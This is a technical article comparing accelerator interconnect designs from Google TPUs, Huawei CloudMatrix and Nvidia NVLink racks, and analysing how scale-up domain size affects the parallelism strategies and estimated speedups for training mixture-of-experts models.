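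Google announced two eighth-generation chips in April 2026, one for training and one mainly for inference. The training chip, TPU 8t, keeps the torus and extends it to 9,600 chips. According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), it has up to four times Ironwood's scale-out bandwidth and twice its scale-up bandwidth, which works out to 19.2 terabits per second counting both directions.

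A TPU 8t pod fills 300 racks, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That is 32 chips per rack, so a 64-chip block would fill two racks. Google also cools the optics with liquid for the first time. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the new pods can route around a faulty link without interrupting the job. He sets a target of more than 97% "goodput", the share of time spent on useful work, but gives no measurements.

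Vahdat said in April that both chips would be generally available later in the year. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more systems in November. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, was updated after that announcement and still lists all four as "coming soon".

### What neighbours-only links are good at

A torus suits collectives that run around a ring. In a ring all-reduce, each chip passes partial sums to the next, so no message travels more than one link. Software can run rings along all three dimensions at once and keep all six of each chip's links busy. Jouppi and colleagues describe users assigning data parallelism to one dimension of the torus and model parallelism to the others.

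Expert parallelism is a much worse fit for a torus. Each token may need an expert on any chip, so every chip sends data to every other, an exchange called an all-to-all. Most of these messages must pass through other chips, using bandwidth on each link along the way. Bernadskiy and colleagues add that congestion is hard to plan for because the model picks the experts as it runs, so the traffic pattern changes with the data.

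The loss is easy to estimate. If traffic is spread evenly, a message travels a quarter of the way around a ring of k chips on average, or k/4 links. Each chip has two links in that dimension. If b is the bandwidth of one link in one direction, the rate x at which each chip can send is limited by the longest side of the torus:

x · (k/4) ÷ 2 ≤ b, so x ≤ 8b/k

For Ironwood, b is 100 gigabytes per second.

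| Ironwood slice | Shape | Most each chip can send in an all-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| 64 chips | 4×4×4 | 200 GB/s |
| 512 chips | 8×8×8 | 100 GB/s |
| 1,024 chips | 8×8×16 | 50 GB/s |
| 9,216 chips | 16×24×24 | 33 GB/s |

A Vera Rubin GPU can send 1,800 gigabytes per second to the other 71 GPUs in its rack in any pattern that doesn't overload a receiver. Even its scale-out connection, at 200 gigabytes per second, is nominally faster than Ironwood's limit for any slice larger than one block. So although a TPU pod has 9,216 chips, it is effectively a much smaller domain for routing tokens to experts.

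*Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for the step that delivers tokens to their experts over the switched fabric of Nvidia's Blackwell NVL72 rack. The faster version took 559 microseconds with the experts spread over eight GPUs and 638 microseconds with 64. Each GPU handled 7,168 tokens of 7,168 two-byte values, with four experts per token, for a total of about 411 megabytes. At the limit of 200 gigabytes per second, a 64-chip Ironwood slice would need about 2,000 microseconds to move the same data. Ironwood's lower bandwidth explains only a little of the gap, since the transfer would take about 700 microseconds if its chips could use all 600 gigabytes per second.

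Google can recover some of this loss by changing the pattern of optical links. A "twisted" torus shifts some of the connections that close the rings, which shortens the longest paths. In tests by Jouppi and colleagues, it multiplied all-to-all throughput by 1.63 on a 128-chip slice and by 1.31 on a 256-chip slice. Green and colleagues used an optimisation program to design irregular networks that keep Google's blocks and optical switches. In simulation, these networks moved all-to-all traffic 1.6 times as fast as the best torus variants, but nobody has reported running them on a real pod. Even if both gains applied in full to a 1,024-chip slice, each chip would send only about 130 gigabytes per second.

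### Google's other layout, for inference

Google has dropped the torus as the main layout for its new inference chip, TPU 8i. Gupta and Mugazambi explain the change by counting hops. In a torus of 8×8×16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around each ring:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

The new layout, Boardfly, cuts this to seven. Four chips share a board, and copper cables connect eight boards into a group in which every board has a direct link to every other. Optical circuit switches then join 36 groups in the same way, for 1,152 chips in total, of which up to 1,024 are active at once. Each board has 16 outside connections and uses 11 within its group. That leaves five per board, or 40 optical links per group, which is enough for a direct link to each of the other 35 groups.

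Gupta and Mugazambi say that Boardfly reduces latency by up to 50% for workloads with heavy communication, and name mixture-of-experts models as a reason for it. In ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026), Vahdat says that Google's usual way of connecting chips "didn't support latency, it supported throughput". This supports Nvidia's preference for short paths between any two chips, at least for inference. But Google kept the torus for training, even though many of the models its customers train are also mixtures of experts. It apparently considers the torus's size and low cost worth the slower all-to-all communication, or expects software to keep each group of experts within a small part of the slice.

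### What Google's pods prove for Nvidia

Google has shown that a scale-up domain can span more than a hundred racks and that software can keep it working as parts fail. Its pods use replaceable optical modules at the edge of each tray, so they are not evidence about co-packaged optics.

Google's optical links also carry much less data between racks than Nvidia's design would. An Ironwood rack has 96 outgoing links at 100 gigabytes per second each, or 9.6 terabytes per second in total. A rack in an NVL576 that kept every GPU's full bandwidth would send out 1.8 terabytes per second from each of its 72 GPUs, or about 130 terabytes per second in total, more than 13 times as much. Google's low figures for the cost and power of its optics therefore don't apply to Nvidia's design.

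Nvidia could not simply replace the spine switches in NVL576 with Google's optical switches, because the spine has to direct each packet as it arrives and the mirrors in Google's switches take milliseconds to move. Google avoids this problem by setting the connections once per job and having the TPUs forward the packets.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is closer to Nvidia's plans. It uses pluggable modules to join up to 384 Huawei Ascend accelerators in what Bernadskiy and colleagues call a fully optical scale-up domain. Devraj and colleagues describe the network as all-to-all and liken it to Nvidia's domains, where every pair of GPUs has the same bandwidth and latency.

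Bernadskiy and colleagues put the total bandwidth at over a petabit (1,000 terabits) per second. If that total counts one direction, each of the 384 accelerators gets about 2.6 terabits, or 330 gigabytes, per second. The whole system would then have about the same scale-up bandwidth as one Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, spread over more than five times as many chips.

If each module carries 400 gigabits per second, this bandwidth requires seven modules per accelerator, or 2,688 in all, and as many again at the switch end of the fibres. Bernadskiy and colleagues give typical energy figures of 13 pJ/bit for linear pluggable modules and 21 for conventional ones, including the host chip's circuits. At those rates, the two ends would together use about 26 to 42 kilowatts. The module counts and power totals are estimates from the total bandwidth, not Huawei's own figures, and they leave out the switch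 chips and any optical links between layers of switches.

Huawei had a strong reason to accept this. Its accelerators are individually slower than Nvidia's best, so it needs more of them to match their computing power in one domain. Metre-long copper cables can't connect hundreds of chips, so Huawei had to use optics. Bernadskiy and colleagues present CloudMatrix as a case where domain size mattered more than power consumption. A company that can buy faster chips has less reason to make the same choice.

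Switching lets accelerators use more of their bandwidth in all-to-all communication. Each accelerator in Huawei's switched CloudMatrix system could in principle use its full 330 gigabytes per second in an all-to-all across 384 accelerators. Google's Ironwood chip has nearly twice the total bandwidth, but it can use at most 100 gigabytes per second in an all-to-all across 512 chips.

| System | Chips in the domain | One-way bandwidth per chip | Layout | Status |
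|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | 9,216 | 0.6 TB/s | Torus | Available |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 1.2 TB/s | Torus | Announced |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,152 | 1.2 TB/s | Boardfly | Announced |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 0.33 TB/s | Switched | Built |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Switched, all copper | In production |

CloudMatrix shows that a company can build a switched domain of several hundred chips with ordinary pluggable modules, without co-packaged optics. It is weaker evidence that Nvidia can do so at NVLink speeds. At full bandwidth, the 576 GPUs of an NVL576 would need 14.4 terabits per second each, or about 8.3 petabits per second together, roughly eight times Huawei's total. With 400-gigabit modules, each GPU would need 36 at its end of the links between racks.

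In September 2025, Huawei announced two much larger systems: the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 accelerators, planned for late 2026, and the Atlas 960, with 15,488, planned for late 2027. Only working systems could show that a switched optical domain works reliably with thousands of chips.

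## How does domain size change the way a model is split across chips?

Google and Huawei have built domains of hundreds or thousands of chips, but a bigger domain helps training only if engineers can divide the model to use the domain's fast links. Of the four usual ways to divide training, expert parallelism benefits most from a bigger domain. Tensor parallelism stops helping at a few dozen GPUs. Pipeline and data parallelism send so little data that the scale-out network can usually carry it.

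The time an exchange takes is a fixed startup latency plus the message size divided by the bandwidth. For small messages, latency accounts for nearly all of that time. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculated how long it takes, excluding startup latency, for each GPU running a trained MoE model to send 32 tokens to their experts and get the results back. The result was 121 microseconds over a 50 GB/s InfiniBand card and 6.7 microseconds over the 900 GB/s links of an NVL72 rack. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports a measured round trip of about 17 microseconds in such a rack with only one token per GPU, nearly all of it startup latency. In training, each GPU sends thousands of tokens at once, so bandwidth matters far more.

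An exchange adds no time if the GPU can keep working while the data travels. To do so, it needs enough calculations that don't depend on the incoming data to fill the wait.

### Tensor parallelism

Under tensor parallelism, GPUs exchange activations, the intermediate values that a layer computes for each token. In both the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, the GPUs gather activations before a pair of matrix multiplications and add up the partial results afterwards. They do this in both the forward and backward passes. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, places these exchanges on the critical path, so the next calculation cannot start until they finish.

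Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-MoE*, a paper on ByteDance's training system, give the number of values each GPU sends for one such part of a layer:

2 · T · h · (n − 1)/n

The amount of data each GPU communicates grows with T, the number of tokens the group is working on, and h, the number of values per token (the model's width). It barely changes as n, the number of GPUs in the group, increases. Each GPU's share of the computation falls as 1/n, so beyond some group size, communication takes longer than computation.

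The textbook's formulas for a feed-forward layer show where that happens. If f is the layer's inner width, C the operations a GPU performs per second and W its bandwidth in bytes per second, then:

computation time = 4·T·h·f ÷ (n·C)

communication time = 4·T·h ÷ W

Computation takes longer than communication only while n, the number of GPUs in a tensor group, is below f·W/C, where f is the model's inner width, W is the link bandwidth and C is the number of operations each GPU sustains per second. An inner width of 50,000 is typical of a very large dense model (one without experts). With GPUs that sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second, the limit is 45 GPUs over 900 GB/s links but only between two and three over a 50 GB/s network card, so engineers keep tensor groups inside the domain.

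The limit on tensor group width depends on bandwidth and computing speed, not on the number of GPUs in the domain, so a 576-GPU domain with the same links would not make wider groups worthwhile. Engineers can ease the limit by splitting an exchange into small tiles and computing on the first tiles while the rest arrive, but the layer still takes at least as long as the slower of the exchange and the computation.

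Some training systems use little or no tensor parallelism. Zhao and colleagues avoided it when they trained DeepSeek-V3 because their H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made to comply with export rules, had less than half the H100's NVLink bandwidth. Jin and colleagues split the attention calculation by position in the text instead, which cuts attention traffic to about a quarter in an eight-GPU domain.

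### Expert parallelism

Each MoE layer needs two all-to-all exchanges in the forward pass. The first, called dispatch, sends tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts, and the second, called combine, returns the results. The backward pass needs two more. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, a guide to Nvidia's open-source training library, count 116 of these exchanges in one forward pass of DeepSeek-V3, which has 58 MoE layers. They give the number of values each GPU sends in one exchange as:

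t · k · h · (n − 1)/n

Here t is the number of tokens on one GPU, and k is the number of experts each token uses. The total number of experts has no effect, and neither does group size once the group has more than a few GPUs.

Expert parallelism scales better than tensor parallelism because a larger group divides its tokens among more GPUs. In Jin and colleagues' formulas, expert-parallel traffic is k/n of tensor-parallel traffic for the same batch, where k is the number of experts per token and n is the number of GPUs. With eight experts per token and 64 GPUs, each GPU sends an eighth as much data as it would under tensor parallelism.

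An expert cannot start until its tokens arrive, so hiding this traffic requires giving the GPU work from a different micro-batch, a small portion of the batch. Yan and colleagues paired the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another and hid 93% of the exchange time on H100s. But communication occupied 20 of each GPU's compute units and made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. The method also needs extra memory for tokens in transit.

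Even in a fast domain, communication can take longer than computation. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when an NVL72 rack runs a trained model with 4-bit numbers, exchanging tokens takes about nine times as long as the experts' calculations. That estimate counts one matrix multiplication per expert, but the experts the paper describes have three, which would lower the ratio to about three. The paper proposes changing the model to compress each token before sending it, so that each exchange carries less data.

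### Pipeline parallelism

*TorchTitan* (2024), a paper on a PyTorch training system, explains that pipeline stages send activations forward and gradients back only between neighbouring stages. For a micro-batch of 4,096 tokens, with 7,168 two-byte values per token, the activations total 59 megabytes. A 50 GB/s network card sends that in 1.2 milliseconds, during which the GPU can work on the next micro-batch. If DeepSeek-V3 runs in four stages, each GPU sends activations to the next stage once about every 15 layers. Its expert exchanges over those layers move more than 200 times as much data.

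The real cost of a pipeline is idle time, known as the bubble. Later stages wait for the first micro-batch to reach them, and earlier stages run out of work at the end. With p stages and m micro-batches, a simple schedule leaves each GPU idle for this fraction of the step:

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 128 micro-batches, GPUs sit idle about 2% of the time in a four-stage pipeline and about 5% in an eight-stage one. If an engineer spreads the same batch over 16 times as many GPUs, each pipeline gets only eight micro-batches, and the idle time rises to 27% and 47%, respectively. Better schedules reduce this idle time, but because faster links do not, a larger domain reduces it only if it lets engineers use fewer stages.

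### Data parallelism

Copies of the model exchange gradients once per step. The amount of data depends on the number of parameters, not the batch size, so a larger batch gives the GPUs more computation to overlap with the same traffic. A GPU can send one layer's gradients while it works on the next layer. In the fully sharded version, each GPU stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest shortly before use. It can also do this while computing, as Sul and colleagues' MoE software for NVL72 racks does.

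*How To Scale Your Model* derives that, to hide the exchange completely, each chip must process more than C/W tokens per step, where C is its computing speed and W is its bandwidth. If several GPUs share one copy of the model, each sends only its own part of the gradients, and the condition then applies to the tokens per copy.

By a rough estimate, DeepSeek-V3 could train on nearly 40,000 GPUs before exchanging gradients over the scale-out network slowed it down. In Nvidia's benchmark of the model, a GB300 GPU sustained 1,233 trillion operations per second. At that speed, with a 100 GB/s network card, a dense model would need about 12,000 tokens per copy to avoid the slowdown. DeepSeek-V3 would need roughly 220,000, because it has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token and must exchange gradients for all of them. Yan and colleagues used a batch of 8,192 sequences of 4,096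 tokens, or 33.6 million tokens, which is enough for about 150 copies at 256 GPUs each.

Engineers therefore nest the groups by how much they communicate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's order, from neighbouring GPUs outward: tensor, context, pipeline and data parallelism. (Context parallelism divides a long text among GPUs.)

### One MoE layer, inside and outside the domain

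For example, a layer with 256 experts might be split across 64 GPUs, with four experts on each. Each token uses eight of the experts. Every GPU starts with 4,096 tokens, each represented by 7,168 two-byte values.

If all 64 GPUs are in one NVL72 rack, each GPU sends:

4,096 × 8 × 7,168 × 2 bytes × 63/64 = 462 megabytes

At 900 GB/s this takes 0.51 milliseconds. Startup latency adds about 2%.

If the same 64 GPUs are split across eight servers, each server is a domain of eight GPUs with 32 experts. Seven-eighths of the copies must then leave the server over the scale-out network. Sending those 411 megabytes per GPU at 50 GB/s takes 8.2 milliseconds, 16 times as long as when all 64 GPUs share one domain.

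Engineers can reduce this traffic in two ways. They can send each token to a server only once, even if it needs several experts there, and let NVLink deliver it to the right GPUs. If the router picks experts evenly, a token's eight experts are in 5.3 of the eight servers on average, and 4.6 of those are remote. Engineers can also limit how many servers the router may choose from for each token. Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-V3 divides its experts into eight groups, one per server, and allows each token to use experts from at most four groups.

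Yan and colleagues timed dispatch for a layer of this shape, with both an ordinary all-to-all and HybridEP, Nvidia's optimised software.

| Layout of the 64 GPUs | Data per GPU over the slowest link | Calculated time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One NVL72 domain | 462 MB | 0.51 ms | 0.93 ms ordinary, 0.68 ms HybridEP (GB200) |
| Eight domains, one copy per expert | 411 MB | 8.2 ms | 9.2 ms ordinary (H100) |
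| Eight domains, one copy per server | 272 MB | 5.4 ms | |
| Eight domains, at most four servers per token | 206 MB | 4.1 ms | 4.6 ms HybridEP (H100) |

HybridEP took 4.6 milliseconds on H100s, which is less than a 50 GB/s card would need for unrestricted routing, so Nvidia presumably ran the test with DeepSeek's routing limit or a similar one.

The GPUs can fully hide these exchanges behind computation only if the computation takes at least as long. If each expert has three matrices with an inner width of 2,048, a GPU performs about 2.9 trillion operations in the forward pass. This takes 2.9 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about what a GB200 sustained in Nvidia's benchmark. Dispatch and combine together take about one millisecond inside the domain, so the computation can cover them. Across eight domains they take at least 8.2 milliseconds, and a network card twice as fast would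 still need 4.1, which is longer than the computation.

An H100 sustained about a third of that computing speed, so the same calculation takes about 7.8 milliseconds. With the attention layers added, that is long enough to cover most of the network traffic, which explains how Nvidia could hide that traffic on H100s. A faster chip on the same network finishes its calculations sooner and has to wait for data, so keeping the expert group inside the domain matters more as chips get faster.

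In this example, domain size also affected the model's design. DeepSeek limited which experts a token could use, partly because its servers held only eight GPUs. When a 64-GPU expert group fits in one rack, that limit has no communication benefit.

### Nvidia's placement rules

Yan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the product of the expert and tensor group sizes no larger than the NVLink domain, and using pipeline stages to go beyond it. The product matters because if engineers spread the experts over 32 positions and divide each expert between two GPUs, 64 GPUs have to exchange data in every layer.

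They also advise against dividing individual experts. For the expert in the example above, the limit f·W/C is below two GPUs even over NVLink, so tensor parallelism would not be worthwhile. For Mixtral, a model with eight experts, placing one expert on each of eight GPUs was faster than dividing the experts among four pairs of GPUs and splitting each expert across its pair. Attention layers have larger matrices and may still need tensor parallelism. Megatron Core therefore lets engineers divide the attention and expert layers differently over the same GPUs, as long as both use the same pipeline stages.

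For a model with 256 experts on an NVL72 rack, Yan and colleagues recommend an expert group of 64 GPUs. Each GPU then holds exactly four experts per layer, whereas 256 experts can't be divided evenly among 72 GPUs. This grouping leaves eight GPUs over in every rack.

Nvidia breaks its own rule on H100s, where the 64-GPU expert group for DeepSeek-V3 spans eight servers. With a group of only eight, each GPU would hold eight times as many experts per layer. To fit the model in the same memory, Nvidia would then need 64 pipeline stages instead of eight, but DeepSeek-V3 has only 61 main layers. It was more practical to send traffic between servers and overlap it with computation. DeepSeek made a similar choice in the original training run, which used 64-GPU expert groups over eight servers, 16 pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

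Nvidia needed only four stages on GB200s. Yan and colleagues attribute the change to memory rather than to the larger domain. A GB200 has 192 gigabytes, compared with 80 on an H100.

Engineers can also break the rule by accident. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, describes how software that didn't know which GPUs shared a rack could spread an expert group across several racks. Training would continue without an error message, but the group's exchanges would run over InfiniBand. Nvidia fixed this by reading each GPU's domain identifier at startup and having the scheduler keep every group on one rack.

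### What 576 or 1,152 GPUs would permit

A 576-GPU domain could hold an expert group of 256 GPUs, with one expert per layer on each. By the formula above, each GPU would send only about 1% more data than in a group of 64. The larger group would mainly free memory on each GPU, which engineers could use to shorten the pipeline. DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB200s has four pipeline stages of 64 GPUs each. If all 256 GPUs formed one expert group, each would store the same total number of experts without a pipeline.

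| Domain size | Expert group for a model like DeepSeek-V3 | Pipeline stages | Experts per GPU in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (H100) | 64, across eight domains | 8 | 4 |
| 72 (GB200) | 64, in one domain | 4 | 4 |
| 576 | 256, in one domain | 1 possible | 1 |
| 1,152 | four groups of 256 in one domain | 1 possible | 1 |

The first two rows are Nvidia's benchmark layouts and the others are calculations. Without a pipeline, each GPU would also run every attention layer, so engineers would have to shard those weights another way, such as with fully sharded data parallelism. Removing the pipeline would also spare engineers from balancing its stages. But the time saved depends on the number of micro-batches. With 128 of them, the four-stage bubble wastes only about 2% of the time, so a 256-GPU training run has little to gain. A run that spreads the same batch over thousands of GPUs would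 gain much more, because each pipeline would process fewer micro-batches.

Wider groups do not reduce the computation in training because, as *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All* explains, with large batches each GPU processes the same number of token-expert pairs whatever the group size. Wider groups help in inference at moderate batch sizes, where loading weights from memory takes much of the time. With 128 tokens per GPU, widening the group from eight GPUs to 64 cut the time for one MoE layer from 182 to 103 microseconds.

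DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the models in that paper, has 384 experts, so it could use a group of 384 GPUs with one expert on each. A larger group helps only if engineers duplicate or divide experts, or design models with more of them. Elango and colleagues make the last option more feasible by compressing tokens and using the saved bandwidth for more experts. With today's models, a 1,152-GPU domain would mostly hold several expert groups. Those groups would exchange gradients over NVLink, but the scale-out network can usually handle that traffic already.

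These layouts also assume full bandwidth between racks. A 256-GPU group spread evenly over four racks would send three-quarters of its data to other racks. If Nvidia gave each GPU only half its bandwidth for that traffic, each exchange would take about 1.5 times as long.

Startup latency could also grow, depending on the software. Sul and colleagues found that when each GPU pushed tokens to the others and signalled each one, the signalling took 39 microseconds with four GPUs and 135 microseconds with 64 GPUs. When each GPU fetched its tokens instead, signalling took at most four microseconds at any size. Groups of several hundred GPUs would need the second method or something like it. Better signalling does not solve the separate problem of waiting for slow chips.

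A larger domain could also help with training on longer contexts. Yan and colleagues recommend 4,096 or 8,192 tokens per GPU when dividing a long text. At 8,192 tokens per GPU, 72 GPUs can hold about 590,000 tokens, while a text of about a million tokens needs 128 GPUs and would fit in a 576-GPU domain. The gain may be modest, though. In the most common method, GPUs pass data around a ring while they compute attention, and the computation grows with the square of the text's length. At 64,000 tokens, attention accounts for 69% of the operations in DeepSeek-V3, which leaves plenty of time for the transfers to finish during the computation, even over the scale-out network. A larger domain would help more with batches that mix long and short texts, because the computation for short texts may not last as long as the transfers.

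Even with an expert group of 64 GPUs, a larger domain leaves fewer GPUs unused. Eight separate NVL72 racks hold one group each and leave 64 GPUs unused in total, while a single 576-GPU domain holds nine groups and uses every GPU.

A dense model would gain the least. It has no experts to spread out, and its tensor groups reach their limit at a few dozen GPUs, which already fit in one rack.

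## How much faster would training run in a larger domain?

Estimates of the speedup range from almost nothing to 2.7 times. The high estimates assume very large models on tens of thousands of GPUs and come from calculations, not working systems. Measurements on today's racks suggest that current models would gain little in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. The case for large domains is stronger for running finished models than for training them.

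A faster network can save only the time that GPUs spend waiting for data. If they wait for a fraction x of each step, removing the whole wait makes training faster by at most this factor:

1 ÷ (1 − x)

If GPUs spend 10% of their time waiting, eliminating the wait would make training at most 11% faster. For training to run 2.7 times as fast, they must have been waiting at least 63% of the time.

### Lightmatter's estimate

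The figure of 2.7 comes from Bernadskiy and colleagues at Lightmatter. They used formulas for computation, memory access and communication to calculate how long a 4.7-trillion-parameter MoE model would take to train on two systems, each with 32,768 GPUs. One system has copper domains of 144 GPUs at 14.4 Tb/s per GPU in each direction, the same size and speed as Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra NVL144. The other uses Lightmatter's optics to build domains of 512 GPUs at 32 Tb/s. In both systems, each GPU has a 1.6 Tb/s Ethernet connection for traffic between domains.

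They also varied the number of experts, from 32 with one used per token to 256 with eight used per token. The experts shrink as their number grows, so the computation stays the same while each token has to reach more of them. To find how much of the gain came from bandwidth, they then gave the copper system 512-GPU domains too but left its links at 14.4 Tb/s. The table gives the copper system's training time as a multiple of the optical system's. The last row is the first row divided by the second, and it estimates how much of the gain came from domain size.

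| | 32 experts, one per token | 256 experts, eight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Copper links, 144-GPU domains | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Same links, 512-GPU domains | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Gain from domain size alone | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The last row is the most relevant to Nvidia's plans, because a Rubin Ultra GPU has 14.4 Tb/s of bandwidth whether its domain holds 144 GPUs or 576.

The gain of 2.1 depends heavily on how the authors divided the model. For both systems, they fixed the tensor groups at 16 GPUs and spread each full set of experts over 32 groups. One set therefore takes 32 × 16 = 512 GPUs, which exactly fills the optical domain, while a copper domain fits only nine of the 32 groups.

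Engineers with 144-GPU domains would arrange the model differently. They could put all 256 experts on 128 GPUs, two to a GPU, and keep the expert traffic on copper. With the paper's eight pipeline stages, each GPU would then hold about 4.5 billion expert parameters. At 16 bytes each, the parameters would take 72 gigabytes, a quarter of a Rubin GPU's memory. This arrangement would probably remove most of the gain from a larger domain.

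Several other assumptions also favour the optical system:

- Every GPU reaches every other through one layer of 512-port switches. Each switch handles about 200 Tb/s, seven times as much as the NVLink switch planned for Kyber.
- Each GPU performs 8.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, nearly four times the peak of a B200, so it spends more of each step waiting. If Nvidia ships only the slower two-die Rubin Ultra, there will be less waiting to remove.
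- The authors describe no limit on how many groups a token may reach, although DeepSeek used one to cut its traffic between servers.
- The communication formula counts only startup delay and transfer time. It leaves out time spent waiting for slow chips, which Devraj and colleagues study.

### More GPUs, same batch

Domain size matters more as a training run uses more GPUs. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) compared domain sizes for a 480-billion-parameter model. Its authors are from Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia, which sells large domains. With 8,000 GPUs, a larger domain made little difference. With 32,000, the paper reports per-GPU utilization of 87% for 32-GPU domains and 68% for eight-GPU domains, so the larger domains would train the model about 1.28 times as fast.

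The percentages are probably not shares of the chips' peak speed, because the paper's graph shows every result relative to that of 32-GPU domains on 16,000 GPUs. The ratio between them is the same either way. The results are presumably simulated, since the paper evaluates large systems with a simulator that was checked against real H100 servers.

The pipeline explains much of the effect. The batch stays at 16 million tokens, or 2,048 sequences, however many GPUs share it. Suppose one copy of the model takes 64 GPUs. A cluster of 32,768 GPUs then trains 512 copies, and each copy gets only four sequences per step. With eight-GPU domains, engineers would divide the 64 GPUs into eight pipeline stages of eight. With 32-GPU domains, they could use two stages of 32. The formula for a simple pipeline schedule gives these idle times:

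| | Eight stages of 8 GPUs | Two stages of 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 GPUs, 16 sequences per copy | 30% | 6% |
| 32,768 GPUs, four sequences per copy | 64% | 20% |

Better schedules reduce all four figures, which is presumably why the authors found so little difference at 8,000 GPUs.

The study supports the step from eight GPUs to 72, which Nvidia has already taken, more than the step from 72 to 576. The largest domain it compares has 32 GPUs. The 480-billion-parameter model also suits wide tensor groups unusually well, because its layers have an inner width of 81,920. Even with this model, communication would take longer than computation in groups of more than about 74 GPUs, assuming 900 GB/s and 10¹⁵ operations per second. The paper is mainly about losses from GPU failures, which are greater in larger domains and would offset some of the gain.

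### Larger models, larger experts

*Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Intel and Georgia Tech, avoided the main weakness of Lightmatter's estimate by using a program to search for the fastest way to divide the model on each system. The program predicts training time from formulas, and its predictions came within 10% of measurements on 64 H100s.

The domain ranged from eight to 1,024 GPUs in a cluster of 8,192. One model had 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, based on outside estimates of GPT-4. The other was a hypothetical successor with 29 trillion parameters and 128 experts. With a scale-out network of 100 GB/s per GPU, the gains level off at a domain of 64 GPUs for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one, which is four GPUs per expert in both cases. Once all the expert traffic fits inside the domain, the remaining scale-out traffic takes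 less than 1% of the running time, so a still larger domain would barely speed up training.

Enlarging the domain past the bend at 64 GPUs can still speed up training. In another test, with a scale-out network twice as fast, the paper reports a performance gap of 25% to 39% between 64-GPU and 128-GPU domains for the 1.8-trillion-parameter model. For the 29-trillion-parameter model, the two sizes performed about the same because neither could hold the expert traffic. A company that doubled its domain from 72 to 144 GPUs might therefore see a large gain on one model and none on a bigger one.

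Current models are much closer in size to the smaller of the two. Xu and colleagues list open models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models.

The experts in the 29-trillion-parameter model are also unusually large. Each has about 1.9 billion parameters, compared with 44 million in DeepSeek-V3, so the program has to split each expert among several GPUs, which makes the group larger. A model of the same total size with many small experts would need a smaller domain, because each GPU could hold several of them.

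Tithi and colleagues also report the share of time GPUs spend on communication that does not overlap with computation. With 64-GPU domains, this share averages 29% for the smaller model and 46% for the larger one. By the formula at the start of this section, perfect links would make training at most 1.4 and 1.9 times as fast, respectively. With the optical network that Tithi and colleagues propose, which gives every GPU in the cluster the same high bandwidth to every other, the shares are still 26% and 30%. For the smaller model, this network performs about as well as 64-GPU domains in clusters of up to 4,000 GPUs, and a gap of 30% appears only in larger clusters.

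The paper also reports a much larger speed-up, 50 to 70 times over current systems, but the two systems use different chips. The newer GPUs in the model have 4.6 times the computing speed of the older ones, ten times the memory bandwidth and more than five times the memory, so this speed-up is not evidence about domain size.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) reports a similar levelling off. The researchers recorded a training run of a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 256 GPUs and simulated the same run on other networks. With domains of four GPUs, 53% of the communication overlapped with computation. The share rose to 79% with domains of 32 GPUs, but only to 81% with domains of 128. Each of the model's expert groups had 32 GPUs, so it already fit in a domain of 32. The researchers also raised the bandwidth at each step, so even the last two-point gain may not be due to domain size.

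### Training on eight-GPU domains

Engineers have trained very large MoE models without large domains. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open models of 2024, on eight-GPU servers, limiting the expert traffic between them and overlapping much of the remaining traffic with computation.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and their colleagues avoid most of this traffic by keeping each expert group inside one server of eight B300 GPUs and using pipeline stages to hold the rest of the model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a 1.2-trillion-parameter model with 128 experts per layer, so each GPU stores 16 of them for an eighth of the layers. On 512 GPUs, the model ran at 858 trillion useful operations per second per GPU. The researchers measured this with random routing, which probably balances the load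 better than a trained router does, so the result is evidence of speed but not of the finished model's quality.

Small domains still had a drawback. To fit the model in memory, the GPUs discarded intermediate values and calculated them again in the backward pass. In a separate test, this reduced throughput by about a fifth. With a larger domain, the researchers could have spread the experts over more GPUs and perhaps avoided some of the recalculation.

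A 2.38-trillion-parameter version with twice as many experts needed expert groups of 32 GPUs, which span four servers. Its speed fell to 689 trillion operations per second. If the whole drop came from splitting the groups across servers, a 32-GPU domain would have made this run about 25% faster. That estimate is rough because the run lasted only nine steps and its speed had not settled.

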